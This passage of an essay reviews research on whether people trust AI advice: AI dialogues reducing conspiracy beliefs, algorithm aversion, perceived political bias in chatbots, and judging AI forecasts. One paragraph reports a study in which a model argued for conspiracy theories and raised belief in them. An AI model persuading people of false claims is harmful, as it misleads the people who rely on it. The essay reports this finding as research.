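The message changed people's own beliefs about climate change much less, by a tenth of a standard deviation at most, and did not directly increase their support for public action. Similarly, *Strong correlational but no causal evidence* reports that messages about scientific agreement on vaccination raised people's estimates of that agreement by about 10 percentage points, but finds no evidence that they made people more supportive of vaccination. So people may learn what experts think without coming to agree with them.

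People may also believe a misleading message as readily as an accurate one. In *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs*, a message that nearly all scientists agree about climate change raised people's average estimate of that agreement from 79% to 92%, and a message that far fewer scientists agree lowered it from 79% to 67%.

Conversations with AI systems have had larger effects on beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello and colleagues asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. A model then argued against those reasons over three rounds of messages. Belief fell by about a fifth on average and was still that much lower two months later. Many psychologists had assumed that such beliefs meet emotional or social needs and that evidence could hardly change them.

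Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, repeated the experiment and removed one feature at a time to find out why it works. In one of their two studies, belief fell by 14.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 1.4 points among people who chatted with the AI about something else. The table shows some of the variations from the other study.

| Version | Average fall in belief |
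|---|---|
| Standard conversation | 10.9 points |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 points |
| Participants warned that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 points |
| AI told to persuade without facts or arguments | 3.8 points |

Removing the facts and arguments was the only change that made a large difference, though the study was too small to rule out moderate effects from the other changes. People who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but even those with fairly low trust moved by about 11 points.

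These results are good news about people, but they are weaker evidence that people would defer to a superhuman system. The conversations worked by giving people reasons they could follow, such as how a steel beam weakens in a fire. If a system was right about a war for reasons nobody could follow, people would have to take its answer on trust, and these experiments didn't test whether they would.

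AI can also persuade people of false claims. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), a model that argued for a conspiracy theory raised belief in it by 13.6 points, about as much as arguing against one lowered it. Truth had some advantage, since 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the model argued against a theory and only 7% did when it argued for one. But as with AI persuasion on policy issues, a change of mind does not prove that the adviser was right.

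### Trusting a machine that makes mistakes

Knowing that an adviser is a machine may raise or lower people's trust in it. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that conversations with an AI reduced belief equally well whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human. But in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) found that belief in Covid-19 conspiracy theories fell by 7 points when participants knew they were talking to an AI and by about 13 when they thought it was a person, apparently because they considered the person more neutral. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people may be more wary of AI on health, or may have become warier of it in general.

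Older experiments with simpler algorithms also had mixed results. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to predict, for example, how well business students had done in their degrees. A statistical model made the same predictions more accurately. Some participants first saw the model's forecasts and how they turned out. Everyone then chose whether to bet their bonus on the model or on a human forecaster. Those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human. They seem to have forgiven a person's mistakes more easily than the model's.

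Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) found the opposite in *Algorithm Appreciation*. Participants made an estimate, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, and could revise it after seeing advice. They moved further towards the advice if they thought it came from an algorithm than if they thought it came from other people. National security professionals relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result.

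The two findings are compatible, because Logg's participants hadn't seen the algorithm make a mistake. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, people learned to rely on an AI assistant with a good record, but that assistant had never been wrong.

No political forecaster can have a perfect record. Of 1,000 events that a perfectly calibrated system gives a 90% chance, about 100 won't happen. An unfriendly newspaper could print one of these misses every week for nearly two years. Publishing the full record is the honest way to prove a system's accuracy, but it also shows people the kind of mistakes that made Dietvorst's participants give up on the model.

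One remedy may be to leave people some control. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst et al., 2018) found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Another may be to compare each wrong forecast with what the best human forecasters predicted for the same event, though the original experiment suggests this may not be enough.

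In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander hopes that good calls by AI systems could slowly restore the respect for expertise that experts' bad calls damaged in the late 2010s and early 2020s. But he is pessimistic in the short term, because every day he sees intelligent, technologically knowledgeable people post claims that a moment's conversation with an AI would correct, sometimes one they are building or investing in.

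### Political slant

People may also reject an AI system because they think it favours the other political side. In 2025 Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andy Hall asked about 10,000 Americans to judge answers from 24 language models to 30 political questions. Respondents perceived nearly all of the models as leaning left, and on many questions Democrats and Republicans agreed on this. The models could seem more neutral when the researchers instructed them to be neutral. An answer that seems slanted may still be correct, since an accurate answer may favour one party.

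DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, measured how much perceived political bias matters. They had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about a belief that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party. In the strongest version, Democrats saw Sam Altman, the head of the company that makes ChatGPT, with Donald Trump, and Republicans saw him with Nancy Pelosi.

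The strongest warning reduced the change in people's beliefs by 28%. Among people who had strongly held the mistaken belief, 34% fully gave it up when they saw no warning, compared with 22% of those who saw the strongest warning. People who had read that warning also wrote more, argued more, and became less willing to let politicians use AI for information on policy.

The conversation kept most of its effect despite the warnings, so facts could still persuade people who suspected bias. But the warnings reduced trust in ChatGPT without giving any evidence of how often it is wrong about economics, and they did so in both parties even though they described the same system in opposite ways. The experiment didn't test whether a good track record would have prevented this loss of trust.

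Even without a warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think that ChatGPT was biased against their party. But the parties have similar general attitudes to AI. In Pew's 2025 surveys, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about its growing use. They differed more in whether they trusted the US government to regulate AI effectively. With a Republican president in office, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in it to do so.

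An AI system could therefore lose one party's trust because of its owner's or regulator's politics, however accurate it is. That is another reason to let both parties choose the test questions and check the results.

### When it is reasonable to reject a forecast

Even someone who takes AI forecasters seriously may reject their forecasts when they are unwelcome. Alexander rejected the low odds that two systems gave to the US–China AI treaty his movement supports. His reason was that AI experts, including safety advocates, have predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters have.

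That reason is sound but incomplete. If forecasters underestimate how fast AI will improve, they may also underestimate how frightened governments will become, and frightened governments are more likely to sign a treaty. But the treaty also depends on diplomacy between the United States and China. That is much closer to the subjects forecasters have predicted well, and knowing a lot about AI doesn't make someone an expert on it.

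One way to test such a reason is to ask whether people would still have given it if they had liked the answer. If the treaty's supporters would have quoted a 60% forecast to donors, their objection that the question was beyond the systems' competence is probably an excuse. People can guard against making such excuses by writing down, before they see any forecasts, which kinds of question they would trust a system to answer.

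People can also give a forecast partial weight instead of fully accepting or ignoring it. Suppose a supporter thinks the treaty has a 20% chance and the system's forecast is 2%. Weighting the two equally gives 11%. Giving the system no weight would be hard to justify unless there were strong evidence that it fails on such questions, or the supporter had important information that the system lacked, such as that the two governments were already holding secret talks.

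Alexander could have accepted the low figure and kept campaigning for the treaty, just as a voter can believe climate scientists and oppose a carbon tax. A small chance of preventing a catastrophe may be worth a lot of money. A donor needs to know how much the campaign would raise that chance, and the two forecasts didn't include an estimate of that effect.

A system with more knowledge than any human would often give answers that seemed wrong to people. In the earlier example, a reader who was 80% sure of the author's competence should have raised their belief in the author's unwelcome conclusion from 10% to 34%. If a long public record had first made the reader 99% sure of the author's competence, that belief should have risen to 49%, and their confidence in the author should have fallen only to 97%. But a record justifies this much trust only if it covers questions of the same kind, and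 in politics people often disagree about whether it does.
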